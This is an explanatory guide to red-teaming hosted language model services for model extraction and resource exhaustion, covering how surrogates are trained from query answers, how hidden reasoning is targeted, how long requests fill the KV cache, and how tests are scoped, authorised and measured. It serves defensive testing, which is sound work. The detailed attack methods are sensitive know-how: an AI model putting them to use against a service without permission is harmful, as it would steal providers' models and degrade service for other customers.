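# Red teaming language model services for model extraction and resource exhaustion: methods and limits

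## The two attacks and why providers rehearse them

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find out what a hostile outsider could do to it. Companies that sell access to large language models use it to study attacks including model extraction and resource exhaustion. Model extraction means copying a model's abilities, parameters or hidden reasoning through its ordinary interface. Resource exhaustion means making a service use so much computation or money that it slows, fails or becomes too costly. An attacker can do either without breaking in, by sending requests much like those that customers send. The harm depends on quantities such as how good a copy an attacker can make from 50,000 answers, or how much machine time one difficult request takes up. Providers measure these by attacking copies of their own services.

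### How a hosted model answers a request

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that range from a single character to a whole word. An English token averages about four characters. Running a trained model, called inference, has two stages, processing the prompt and writing the output. Their costs are very different, so providers usually charge more for output tokens than for prompt tokens.

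In the prefill stage, the serving software splits the prompt into tokens and runs them through the model. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the accelerator (the specialised chip, usually a GPU, that does the arithmetic) can process the tokens in parallel and work near full capacity. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer, so the time to first token (the wait before an answer begins) depends largely on the length of the prompt and any time spent in a queue.

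The rest of the answer comes from decode. The model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again to produce the next, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes. Each pass has to fetch the model's parameters, the billions of learned numbers that make it up, from memory. With a single user, all that fetching produces only one token, so memory speed limits the pace more than arithmetic speed does. The average wait between tokens is called the time per output token. Many current models also write intermediate steps before they answer. These steps also go through decode and take as much computation per token as the answer, whether or not the user sees them.

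Every new token depends on the ones before it. For each token so far, every layer of the model (one step in a long sequence of calculations) has produced two sets of numbers, keys and values, that later tokens will need. The software keeps them in accelerator memory so as not to compute them again at each pass. This store is the KV cache: the working state of every request in progress. In a conventional design its size is

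$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

where the 2 stands for keys plus values, and heads are parallel units within a layer. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes a number that makes 327,680 bytes, about a third of a megabyte, for every token. A conversation of 30,000 tokens occupies almost 10 gigabytes until its answer ends. Newer designs shrink the figure considerably, but memory remains scarce, because the parameters have to fit there too.

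Serving one user at a time would waste computing capacity, since fetching the parameters takes the same time whether one request or fifty use them. Serving software therefore decodes many users' requests as a batch, generating one token for each per pass, and adds new requests as old ones finish. Batching makes hosted models affordable, but it also means that unrelated customers share a fixed amount of memory. A few very long requests can take the room of dozens of short ones and delay other customers' requests, and some attacks on serving systems exploit this sharing. The provider also has to accept each request without knowing how long its answer will be, while the sender can do a lot to influence that length.

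### Model extraction

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, define the attack by what the attacker has to work with. The attacker can send prompts and see answers, with no view of the inside, and has a query budget: the number of requests the attacker can make. The model behind the service is the target model, $M$. The attacker sends it $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, records the answers, and uses the pairs to train a surrogate, $M'$:

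$$M' = \arg\min_{M' \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(M'(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models the attacker could train and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the surrogate's answer is from the target model's. This is ordinary supervised training with the target model's answers as labels. The survey also describes fine-tuning a smaller model that already handles language, so the attacker doesn't have to train one from scratch.

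The attacker copies the model's behaviour this way, either all of it or one valuable part, such as writing code. Somebody who wants a cheap coding assistant only needs a surrogate that does well on coding tasks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites theoretical results that exact extraction is impossible and that building a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. These results give no protection against such a surrogate, because it doesn't have to match the original on every input.

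Other extraction attacks target the model's parameters or facts about its architecture, which the attacker tries to infer from what the interface returns. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, but they consider partial recovery of important components a real risk.

The remaining extraction target is protected reasoning, the intermediate steps that a provider withholds or only summarises. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of large AI developers, calls these steps a prime target. They make good training material because they show how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Attackers can ask for them directly, or indirectly by having the model criticise someone else's reasoning or explain a grade it has given. Hiding the reasoning text blocks only one way of getting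 at it, so a provider still has to test the others.

Motives also differ. *Extract AI Model*, an entry in the D3FEND knowledge base run by the US research organisation MITRE, lists avoiding per-query fees and stealing intellectual property as motives. *Model Extraction*, from the research institute RAND, adds that attackers can search a stolen copy for weaknesses before they attack the original. It rates the difficulty of extraction as low to moderate and the consequence as high. The low end of the difficulty rating assumes a service without the safeguards a provider would want to test, such as access controls or query limits.

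Training one model on another's outputs is also an ordinary technique, called distillation. Developers use it to turn a large, expensive model into a small one that runs on a phone, or to fit a model to a specialised field. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence for an open model. In such cases the developer may be able to train on the original model's internal activations or full probabilities. Unauthorised distillation, called adversarial distillation, is the most common form of model extraction and the form used in the extraction campaigns of 2026. It usually relies on outputs alone, often involves covert access, and often breaks the provider's terms of use.

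Model extraction differs from legitimate use of a model's outputs in whether the provider permits it, which a request does not show. The Forum acknowledges that every method it describes has benign uses, which makes detection hard. A university group that collects worked solutions to build a test set may send the same prompts as a company that is cloning the model. The Forum's members have a commercial interest in which uses count as extraction, but its safety argument does not depend on that interest, because a surrogate can acquire the target model's abilities without its safety measures.

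### Resource exhaustion

Lost availability is the older of the two harms. MITRE D3FEND's *Denial of AI Service* describes attackers degrading a service or shutting it down by flooding it with requests or sending inputs designed to require heavy, useless computation. AI services are attractive targets because the specialised hardware they run on is expensive and a bottleneck.

A denial of wallet attack drives up the bill for a service while leaving it running. MITRE calls this cost harvesting, and according to MITRE D3FEND's *Cost Harvesting*, an attacker can do it with many simple queries or a few very demanding ones. Software agents, which call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, give attackers another method, since hostile text in the material an agent is working with can trigger further calls.

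The same traffic can either slow the service or raise the victim's costs, depending on how the victim has set up the service. If the number of machines is fixed, excess work queues and customers wait. If the service scales automatically, it rents more machines, so customers notice little, but the victim gets a larger bill at the end of the month.

The financial harm also depends on who pays for the tokens. An attacker who pays the full list price for every token does the provider little financial harm. The provider loses money when usage costs more to serve than the attacker pays for it, as can happen on free tiers and flat subscriptions. A business that has built a free chatbot on a provider's model is more exposed, because it pays per token for whatever strangers type into the chatbot. Testers express the imbalance as an amplification factor, which is the cost an attack imposes on the defender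 divided by its cost to the attacker. If an attack costs the attacker one dollar and the defender twenty, the factor is 20.

### Why the two belong in one exercise

The best-known argument for treating the two attacks together comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Its entry *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* attributes service disruption, financial loss and the cloning of a model's behaviour to one class of vulnerability, in which an application lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inference. Four of the entry's seven examples exhaust resources, and three target the model itself. Several of the recommended controls work against both attacks, especially rate limits (caps on use per short interval), quotas (caps on total use over a longer period) and the logging of unusual consumption.

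In August, OWASP (2026) issued a new edition that moved unbounded consumption up from tenth place to sixth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the entry still includes model cloning. The emphasis has moved to cost asymmetry. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the new text, OWASP now considers limits on the number of requests insufficient by themselves and asks for controls that count tokens and cap spending. Practitioners' votes count for three quarters of the ranking and 7,714 recorded incidents for the remaining quarter, so the higher rank is weak evidence that such attacks have become more frequent.

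Grouping the two attacks is also practical because both tests need the same isolated copy of the service, the same accounts and the same meters. Protected reasoning connects the attacks directly, since the hidden steps are what an extractor would most like to have, and a short question can trigger that computation at the provider's expense.

Still, inference without limits, the cause common to both attacks, explains less about extraction than about exhaustion. RAND describes copying a model using thousands of question-and-answer pairs. Even 50,000 pairs, collected over 30 days, require little more than one request a minute, which is too little traffic to form a queue or overheat a chip. The attacker may also pay every invoice on time. A dashboard that would reveal an exhaustion attack within minutes can show nothing unusual throughout, and the provider discovers the loss only when a rival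 model appears, if at all. Unlimited inference makes extraction easier, but a sensible limit set to protect the machines may leave it entirely feasible.

Other taxonomies also separate the two attacks, for related reasons. Vassilev and colleagues put model extraction under privacy, which they define to include the confidentiality of the model, and "energy-latency" attacks, which drive up computation, under availability. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's 2025 entry to the classical software weaknesses of resource exhaustion and economic denial of service, leaving out model copying. A joint exercise therefore makes sense as long as each attack has its own measure of success.

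### What an attack adds to a review or a load test

A design review can establish that a control exists, for example by finding a limit of 60 requests a minute in the plans and confirming that the gateway enforces it. The review does not show whether that limit is tight, because the gateway counts a one-line question and a book-length prompt as one request each.

In an ordinary load test, engineers replay traffic that resembles their customers' at rising volume until the waits become unacceptable. The result holds for that mix of traffic, but an attacker can choose a different one. If customers' answers average 500 tokens and the service permits 16,000, an average request in the test requires one thirty-second of the decoding that an attacker's request could. Load testers also discard the answers, whereas a team testing for extraction keeps them and trains a surrogate model on them, which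 is the only direct way to learn how useful they are for copying the original.

Red teamers who work for the provider also have the advantage of inside knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study attacks by adversaries with full knowledge of a system mainly to test it against the worst case, including an adaptive attacker who knows the defences and changes method in response. They give two reasons for such tests. First, they judge that motivated and well-resourced attackers can circumvent the standard measures against extraction, which are query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. Second, researchers have repeatedly published defences against evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters an input so that a classifier gets it wrong, that held against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones. Applying this evidence about classifiers to rate limits and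 quotas is an analogy, but it seems a fair one, because a quota that only honest customers have used has not been tested against even a weak attacker.

Testers can file their findings under several public catalogues, whose contents and numbering can change between editions. ATLAS, MITRE's knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, has separate numbers for extraction (AML.T0024.002), denial of service (AML.T0029) and cost harvesting (AML.T0034). It changes quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques in version 5.1.0 of November 2025, up from 66 a month earlier, and dates version 5.4.0 to February 2026. MITRE (2026) has also begun to write playbooks for imitating such attacks, and the initial scenarios include prompt injection against company chatbots. NIST's taxonomy changes more slowly, and the March 2025 edition is still the final one. Its identifiers for extraction (NISTAML.031)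 and energy-latency attacks (NISTAML.014) appear in the index for predictive AI but not in the one for generative AI, although Vassilev and colleagues say in the text that model extraction applies to both. OWASP's entry is now LLM06:2026, and LLM10, the number cited in older test plans, now refers to improper output handling. RAND's guide is undated and has no such numbering, and is more useful for explaining the risk to managers than for labelling a result.

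## Setting the scope and building the test environment

A red team needs a question narrower than "Are we safe?", such as whether an outsider with one paid account, $150 to spend on the model's answers and a month to work could train a surrogate that writes code nearly as well as the target model. The scope is the document that fixes these details. The team writes it before sending the first request, because a team that picks its success criterion afterwards can make almost any result look good or bad.

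### The example service

The worked examples use numbers from an invented service. It accepts at most 8,000 input tokens per request and returns at most 4,000 output tokens. Its KV cache has room for 400,000 tokens. The service has 20,000 accounts, each of which may send 60 requests a minute. Customers pay $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens.

| | Typical request | Largest request |
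|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Output tokens | 300 | 4,000 |
| Price | $0.0022 | $0.024 |
| KV cache use when the answer ends | 1,300 tokens | 12,000 tokens |
| Number that fit in the KV cache at that length | 307 | 33 |

The largest request costs the customer about 11 times as much as a typical one and uses about nine times the memory, yet both count as one request toward the rate limit. The limit also does little to prevent copying, since a single account can send 50,000 typical requests in about 14 hours for $110.

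### What the scope fixes

The team first identifies the asset, meaning whatever the attack would take or damage. For extraction, this might be the model's coding ability or its protected reasoning. For resource exhaustion, it might be response times for paying customers or a monthly budget. The team also chooses which layer to attack. Microsoft's advice on planning such exercises separates the base model with its safety system, which testers usually reach through an API, from the finished application, which they should test through its user interface. Results can differ between the two layers. For example, if an application adds 6,000 tokens of instructions to every prompt, the model must process them even for a one-line question, and a test of the base model alone would miss this.

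The next part of the scope is the attacker's access. With the least access, the attacker sends text and gets text back. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each candidate token was, or summaries of the protected reasoning. Tools such as web search also widen access, because one request can set off many model calls. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable definition of text-only access, in which the attacker may know the model's family and the field it serves, but has no access to its parameters, token probabilities or training data and doesn't know any detector's threshold.

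The description of access should also cover timing. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a resource exhaustion attack for an ordinary customer's account. The attacker estimates how full the KV cache is from the pauses between streamed tokens. A provider that buffers its output before sending it removes that signal. If the scope lists only "text", testers may disagree about whether the attacker gets the timings.

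Tests also differ in how much the testers know about the system. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) distinguishes black-box tests, in which testers know nothing of a system's internals, from white-box tests, in which they have its design, with gray-box tests in between. Testers who have the design find weak points faster, but they then need to show that the attacker in the scope could have found them too. Even an attacker described as black-box can have an advantage. Wang and colleagues use the term because their attacker has no inside access to the victim's system, but they trained the attacker's estimator on a matching system. An outsider who doesn't know what hardware a provider uses would probably do worse.

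The budget has three parts (money, time and number of accounts), and each affects the others. On the example service, an account that sends the largest requests at full rate spends $1.44 a minute. An attacker with one account and $100 would spend $86.40 in a one-hour test, so time would run out before money. With ten accounts, the $100 would last about seven minutes.

The success criterion needs a threshold and a number of runs. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Japan AISI warns that the result of a single attempt, whether success or failure, may not hold later against the live system. For extraction, the criterion also has to specify whether it measures capability or fidelity, because among the six attacks that Liu and colleagues compared, one of the best for capability came last for fidelity. For resource exhaustion, it has to specify whose waiting time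 counts, because an attacker who requests very long answers may wait a long time for them without delaying anyone else.

Japan AISI also asks teams to decide in advance whether to point out that an attack might work, gather evidence that it probably would, or carry it out. The first is sometimes enough. For example, a team can find by simple division that 33 of the largest requests fill the example service's memory. But nobody can work out on paper how good a surrogate would be, and predicting how much longer customers would wait is hardly easier.

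### Authorisation and outside consent

Test traffic looks like an attack, so the testers need written authorisation that lists the accounts, machines and dates, and names the person who can stop the exercise. Japan AISI recommends that management approve the exercise and that the attack planners be independent of the managers responsible for the service. For outside testers, it recommends a contract that covers confidentiality, security measures and audits, prohibits subcontracting, and states who is liable if something goes wrong.

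A provider can authorise attacks only on what it controls. Many providers rent their machines from a cloud host, and many businesses build on another company's model, so an exercise may need consent from the cloud host, the model's owner, or both.

Microsoft lets Azure customers run penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) on their own resources without asking first. Outside testers need explicit written authorisation from the owner. Microsoft bans all denial-of-service testing, including simulations, even if the owner has authorised it, but it encourages customers to generate traffic that tests surge capacity within their own applications. For a language model, the line between denial-of-service testing and surge testing is unclear. A team that sends 40 long requests to see whether its own service slows down could describe the test either way, so it should get a written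 answer from Microsoft or run the test elsewhere. Microsoft may also interrupt legitimate tests that its automated abuse detection flags, and it advises testers to keep their authorisation at hand.

The rules for Amazon Web Services (AWS) depend more on traffic volume. AWS requires no approval for penetration tests of resources in a customer's own account, but it forbids security assessments of its own services, which seems to rule out testing a model that it hosts as a managed service. AWS classes deliberate attempts to overwhelm a target with traffic as distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) tests. Its *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* lets approved partners run such tests at up to 50,000 requests a second, and anyone who needs an exception must apply at least 14 days ahead. AWS can order a test stopped at any time and treats the results as its own confidential information, which matters to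 a team that hopes to publish them.

The host's limits suit network floods. Forty requests of the largest size fall far below those limits but still need more memory than the example service has, so staying within the limits does not protect customers.

A business that builds on another company's model faces stricter terms. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 prohibits model extraction attacks as a form of reverse engineering. It also forbids customers to circumvent rate limits and, with narrow exceptions, to use outputs to develop competing models. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists "unsolicited safety testing" among disallowed uses. A customer who breaches the agreement's restrictions loses its protection against claims for indirect damages such as lost profits, so an unauthorised exercise could cost far more than the API bill. The word "unsolicited" suggests that OpenAI can consent to testing.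 The order form is a natural place to record that consent because it overrides the rest of the agreement wherever the two conflict.

Without the upstream provider's consent, the business can still test its own part of the system. It can replace the upstream model with a stub, a simple program that returns text of realistic length at a realistic speed, then attack its own gateway, limiter and billing. Where a commercial service limits queries, Japan AISI advises testers to avoid both floods of requests and single requests heavy enough to exhaust resources.

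Testers need to check the licence of any open-weight model they use. Liu and colleagues published their benchmark's code, but state that it does not authorise anyone to extract or imitate a model, and that users must comply with model licences, data licences and terms of service.

### Spending caps, stopping rules and custody of the surrogate

The team sets separate budgets for what the simulated attacker may spend at list prices and what the exercise may actually cost. The actual cost is hard to predict on a service that scales automatically, because a successful denial-of-wallet test produces a real bill. Spending alerts arrive too late to help much, so the team should instead set a hard maximum on the number of machines before the test.

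Japan AISI recommends agreeing before the test on the likely damage, the criteria for stopping and the steps for repair. Resource exhaustion tests need an automatic stop because the engineer on duty may not have read the first alert before memory runs out. One account at its rate limit can send sixty prompts of 8,000 tokens, or 480,000 tokens in total, and fill the example service's memory within a minute if the answers run long. The automatic stop must cancel requests in progress as well as refuse new ones, since those in progress still hold memory.

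Staff might mistake a real attack during the exercise for part of the test. A private list of test accounts lets the person in charge tell the two apart. Japan AISI also suggests asking for temporary changes to monitoring, such as suppressed alerts, to avoid an excessive number of detection logs. That is sensible for many exercises, but here the changes must not affect the rate limiter or the classifiers that detect extraction, because the team is testing how well those work.

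The better the surrogate, the more protection it needs. If it leaks, attackers can use it as the kind of "training range" that RAND warns about. The team therefore appoints a custodian, keeps the surrogate on machines without internet access, bans its use in products and sets a deletion date. The custodian also has to delete backups, intermediate versions and the collected answers, because anyone with the answers could train the surrogate again. The team can keep the prompts, training settings and scores, which are enough to repeat the test later with fresh answers.

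### Four places to run the test

The possible environments range from a public model in a laboratory to the live service.

| Place | What it reproduces | What it costs | What it can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight stand-in: a public model on the team's own machines | How an attack or defence works in general, and how common serving software behaves | Least, often a single server | Very little outside the laboratory |
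| Scaled-down replica: the real model and software on fewer machines | The target model's answers, its serving behaviour and any limits the team copies | Accelerators for at least one full copy of the model, and upkeep whenever production changes | The model's secrecy, if security is weaker than in production |
| Staging system: the place where engineers try out releases | The gateway, accounts, limiter and billing code | Little new hardware, but delayed releases | Other teams' work, and any database or login system that production shares |
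| Fenced part of production: live machines that serve only test accounts | Nearly everything, including the current classifiers and thresholds | Capacity that customers could have used | Customers, if load or side effects cross the fence |

A team can use a stand-in model to study attack methods, discard those that don't work and debug its tools. Liu and colleagues, for example, used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the target and started the surrogate from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because they controlled both models, they could change one condition at a time. They caution that the results may change with the pair of models, the field or the deployment, so a team should not report numbers from a stand-in as a measure of its own service's exposure.

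A replica can mislead if it has less memory than the real service but receives requests of the same size. Suppose the team gives its replica of the example service a tenth of the original memory, enough for 40,000 tokens. One request of the largest size then takes up 30% of the memory instead of 3%, and three such requests nearly fill it instead of 33. Using a tenth as many attack accounts doesn't correct this, because each request is as big as before. Large services often run several identical copies of a model, and it is better to reproduce one copy at full size than to scale down the whole service.

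A staging environment has the real code but seldom the real load or hardware, and Japan AISI tells teams that test outside the live environment to expect different results. Tests in production are harder to contain. Even if a section set aside for testing has its own accelerators and queue, its traffic usually shares a gateway and billing system with all other traffic. Japan AISI warns that tests on a live system can lower service quality and disturb its defences. A system that learns from its traffic may also learn from the attack, so the team must check beforehand how fully it can restore the system's earlier state.

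Extraction and resource exhaustion need different test environments. Extraction requests spread over a month are too sparse to slow the service for anyone else, so the team can send them through an isolated part of production, where the real classifiers will check them. A resource exhaustion test succeeds by delaying other customers' requests, so the team should run it on a replica with simulated customers.

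### What a replica has to copy

For extraction, the model version matters most because the surrogate learns from that version's answers. If the replica runs an old version, the team measures how well an outsider could copy a model that the provider no longer sells. A newer version may refuse more often or reason at greater length, and longer answers also take up more memory. The provider's system prompt and temperature setting affect the answers too, so the replica needs the same ones.

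If the test environment runs different serving software from the real service, a test can find a problem that the real service doesn't have. Wang and colleagues filled 50 to 75% of a test workload with requests built to draw out very long answers, and other users' time to first token rose by only about 3 to 5.7%. They attribute the small increase to continuous batching, in which the software admits a new request as soon as another finishes. Older software that holds a whole batch until its longest answer ends would have delayed those users seriously.

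Settings within the same package also matter. The attack by Wang and colleagues relied on a first-come, first-served queue and the absence of a memory quota for each customer. They think that letting smaller requests go ahead of one that doesn't fit would remove most of the blocking, although answers already in progress would still slow down. A replica on default settings would overstate the danger to a provider that has made this change. Some packages also reuse stored keys and values when prompts repeat, so a test that replays one prompt thousands of times will understate how much memory an attack would use. OWASP recommends timeouts, limits on queued work and graceful degradation under load, among other measures. If production has these and the replica doesn't, the replica will finish requests that the real service would have cut off.

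The test environment should have room in memory for as many tokens as the live service, because too little memory makes a weak attack look dangerous and too much hides a real weakness. Wang and colleagues found that, with the strength of the attack held constant, spreading the model over four GPUs instead of two cut users' waits substantially, and using eight neutralised the attack. Matching gigabytes is not enough, because the number of tokens that fit depends on how they are stored. At the 327,680 bytes per token of Llama 3 70B, the example service's 400,000 tokens take up 131 gigabytes, but the same space would fit 800,000 tokens if each number were stored in one byte instead of two.

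Engineers may loosen rate limits on a test system so that their automated checks can run. If the replica inherits those limits, an attack will look easier than it would be in production. Classifier thresholds are harder to copy, because a threshold that flags the most unusual 1% of requests in production may flag far more or far fewer on a replica with different ordinary traffic. The team has to compare both the thresholds and the share of harmless requests flagged on each system.

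The team can't calculate an amplification factor without reproducing billing, which determines what an attack costs each side. The test copy needs the service's free credits and its rules on failed requests, since these can make an attack cheaper than the list price implies. It also needs the same delay before usage is recorded on the account. If the example service updated its records once an hour, an account could exceed its spending cap by as much as $86.40 before the cap took effect.

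Finally, the replica needs realistic background traffic. An idle replica has no customers whose waits the team can measure, and the attacker has to fill all of its memory. If customers' requests already occupy 240,000 of the example service's 400,000 tokens, 13 of the largest requests fill the rest, whereas an idle system takes 33. Wang and colleagues reproduced traffic patterns from BurstGPT, a collection of 10.31 million records of real requests, and found that ordinary traffic could cut the cost of their attack by 40%.

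The mix of other users' requests also changes the result. On Qwen3-8B, the same attack multiplied the time to first token by 75.6 when the other users sent short instructions and by 41.0 when they held long conversations. A provider can rebuild its own mix from logs of arrival times and token counts, without any customer's text. Testing classifiers that read content also requires realistic text, which the team can draw from public collections such as LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of Liu and colleagues' query sources.

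### A one-page scope for the example service

This scope starts with a weak attacker who has one account and text-only access. If that attacker succeeds, the provider has a problem to fix before it pays for harder tests. If the attacker fails, the team can change one row at a time, such as by adding accounts or token probabilities, to see which change lets the attack succeed. The thresholds and budgets are examples, and a real provider would set them based on the harm it wants to prevent.

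| | Extraction | Resource exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an outsider copy much of the model's coding ability? | Can one customer make the others wait? |
| Asset | Coding ability of the current model version | Other customers' time to first token |
| Access | Text only, without token probabilities, reasoning summaries or tools | Text and the timing of streamed tokens, without tools |
| Accounts | 1 | 1 |
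| Attacker's money | $150 for answers and $2,000 for training | $100 per run |
| Time | 30 days | 1 hour per run |
| Query budget | 50,000 requests | 3,600 requests per run, the most the rate limit allows |
| Success criterion | On 1,000 unseen coding tasks, the surrogate closes at least half the gap between its starting score and the target model's | For 5 minutes in a row, at least 5% of other customers' requests wait more than 5 seconds for a first token |
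| Runs | 3 surrogates, of which at least 2 must meet the criterion | 10 runs, reported as an attack success rate |
| Place | Fenced part of production | Replica with a 400,000-token KV cache and realistic background traffic |
| Cap on real spending | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Both tests follow the same rules:

- **Authorisation:** The head of engineering signs the scope, which lists the testers, accounts, machines and dates. The cloud host and any upstream model provider consent in writing where their terms require it.
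- **Stopping:** A switch cancels all test requests if real customers' median time to first token rises 20% above normal, if spending reaches 80% of the cap, or if test requests reach a machine outside the agreed list. The engineer on duty can also stop the exercise at any time without giving a reason.
- **Urgent findings:** The testers report a critical weakness on the day they find it, without waiting for the final report.
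- **Custody:** One named person controls the surrogates and the collected answers, deletes them with all backups within 30 days of the final report, and signs a record of the deletion.

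## Measuring how good a copy can be trained from the answers

Under the scope for the example service, the team must carry out an extraction and score the result to find out whether an outsider with 50,000 requests could train a surrogate that closes half the gap between its starting score and the target model's. The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues is a useful template. It covers six attacks, ten defences and two ways of rewriting defended answers, all with text-only access. Some of its results also show how a careful test can produce a score that is hard to interpret.

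### The four stages

An extraction consists of acquiring queries, collecting the responses, training the surrogate and evaluating it. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the attacker assembles a dataset and trains on it:

$$D = \{(q_i, r_i)\}_{i=1}^{B}, \qquad f_S = \text{Train}(D)$$

Here $q_i$ is the $i$-th query, $r_i$ is its response, $B$ is the query budget and $f_S$ is the surrogate. "Train" covers the whole training procedure, including the model the attacker starts from, so two attackers with the same $D$ can get different surrogates. The response $r_i$ can be the target model's ordinary answer, an answer altered by a defence, or an altered answer that the attacker has rewritten. Comparing surrogates trained on each kind shows the effects of the defence and the rewriting.

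For the first stage, Liu and colleagues built a pool of 100,000 prompts, of which 80% are real chat requests and the rest are questions from eleven public datasets. Four of the attacks (SeqKD, LoRD, SODA and GAD) take their queries directly from the pool. Model Leeching, an attack published in 2023, puts pool prompts into templates. QEDKS generates its own queries. With a budget of 1,000 queries, it expanded three seed questions into 498 template questions and 499 follow-ups to earlier answers. The follow-ups count toward the budget, just as a provider would count them.

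The choice of prompts can determine how good the copy is. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that copying a model's general behaviour takes far more data than copying one valuable ability, because the attacker can use every query on that ability. A team testing whether an attacker could copy a model's coding ability should therefore send coding questions, since a pool that is four fifths chat would understate the risk.

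Collecting the responses is cheap. On the example service, 10,000 typical queries cost $22 and take 2 hours 47 minutes at 60 a minute. The cost depends more on the length of the answers than on their number. A request with 1,000 input tokens and the full 4,000 output tokens costs $0.017, so the $150 in the scope covers all 50,000 typical requests but only about 8,800 of these long ones. A test of 10,000 queries is small compared with the more than 16 million exchanges that Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to three AI laboratories.

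Liu and colleagues collected the answers to the pool queries once for each budget and gave the same set to every attack that used them. They set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick its most likely token. Chance differences between answers therefore couldn't favour one attack over another.

The attacks differ most in the third stage. SeqKD, QEDKS and Model Leeching train the surrogate to reproduce the target model's answers, although Model Leeching first reduces each answer to its result. The other three also use text that the surrogate generates during training. LoRD repeatedly compares the surrogate's attempts with the target model's answer. SODA trains the surrogate to prefer the target model's answer to its own. GAD trains a second model to distinguish the surrogate's answers from the target model's, and uses that model's output to correct the surrogate. All six attacks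 adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which reduced the compute needed for training.

### Capability and fidelity

Liu and colleagues measured capability as accuracy on six public tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics. With $a_t$ as the share of questions answered correctly on test $t$, the score is

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6} a_t$$

Each test counts equally, so the largest, with 14,042 questions, doesn't swamp the smallest, with 817.

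The benchmark measures fidelity by sending 3,000 open-ended prompts to both the original model and the surrogate, then comparing each pair of answers with BERTScore. BERTScore uses a separate language model to represent the words of both texts as numbers that reflect meaning, then scores how closely the words match. After rescaling, identical texts score 1, unrelated texts score about 0, and scores can be negative. Because a surrogate can pass multiple-choice tests and still write badly, the benchmark also records repetition, which is the share of four-token sequences in an answer that duplicate another in the same answer.

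These results are for the benchmark's Llama pair, a 70-billion-parameter target model and an 8-billion-parameter starting model, at a budget of 1,000 queries. MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Attack | Average accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 61.10 | 58.64 | 84.84 | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05 | 63.35 | 77.48 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
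| LoRD | 57.41 | 46.40 | 84.46 | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | 61.12 | 58.47 | 85.06 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | 55.80 | 35.10 | 86.05 | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | 59.10 | 58.52 | 84.08 | 0.349 | 0.119 |

The methods' ranking depends on the metric. QEDKS has the highest fidelity but only the fourth-highest average accuracy. It trains on complete answers, so the surrogate learns how the target model writes. Model Leeching trains on results alone, and its surrogate solves nearly as many problems as any other but writes nothing like the target model. GAD has the best mathematics score but the worst average accuracy, and more than half of the four-token sequences in its answers are repeats.

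A team should choose its main measure according to the loss it fears. Capability matters most if the team is worried about a cheap rival product. If it is worried that attackers will rehearse on a copy, fidelity matters most, because a weakness in the copy is useful to them only if the target model shares it. BERTScore is a poor guide for code, because two programs can look almost identical while only one of them works. For the example service, the team could instead count how often the copy's program and the target model's program pass and fail the same tests.

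Small differences in the table mean little. SODA leads SeqKD by 0.02 percentage points, but in the benchmark's rewriting experiment, a SeqKD surrogate with the same model pair and budget, also trained on undefended answers, scored 58.29%, 2.8 points below SeqKD's figure in the table. If two runs of one attack can differ that much, the top three attacks are tied. This is a good reason to train three surrogates, as the scope requires.

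### The effect of a larger budget

Liu and colleagues repeated four of the attacks with budgets of 100 and 10,000. Each cell gives average accuracy in percent, then fidelity.

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70 / 0.343 | 61.10 / 0.337 | 60.54 / 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86 / 0.344 | 61.12 / 0.338 | 61.44 / 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68 / 0.337 | 61.05 / 0.073 | 56.30 / −0.009 |
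| QEDKS | 59.88 / 0.350 | 59.10 / 0.349 | 57.69 / 0.350 |

Increasing the number of answers from 100 to 10,000 barely changed the capability of two surrogates and reduced that of the other two. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions and came from the same family as the target model. SeqKD processed its examples in groups of at least 32, so with 100 queries it updated the surrogate three or four times at most. The surrogate can't have learned much from so few updates, yet it scored 60.7%. Nearly all of this capability was probably there before the first query, so the result doesn't show that a provider can safely let an outsider have 10,000 answers.

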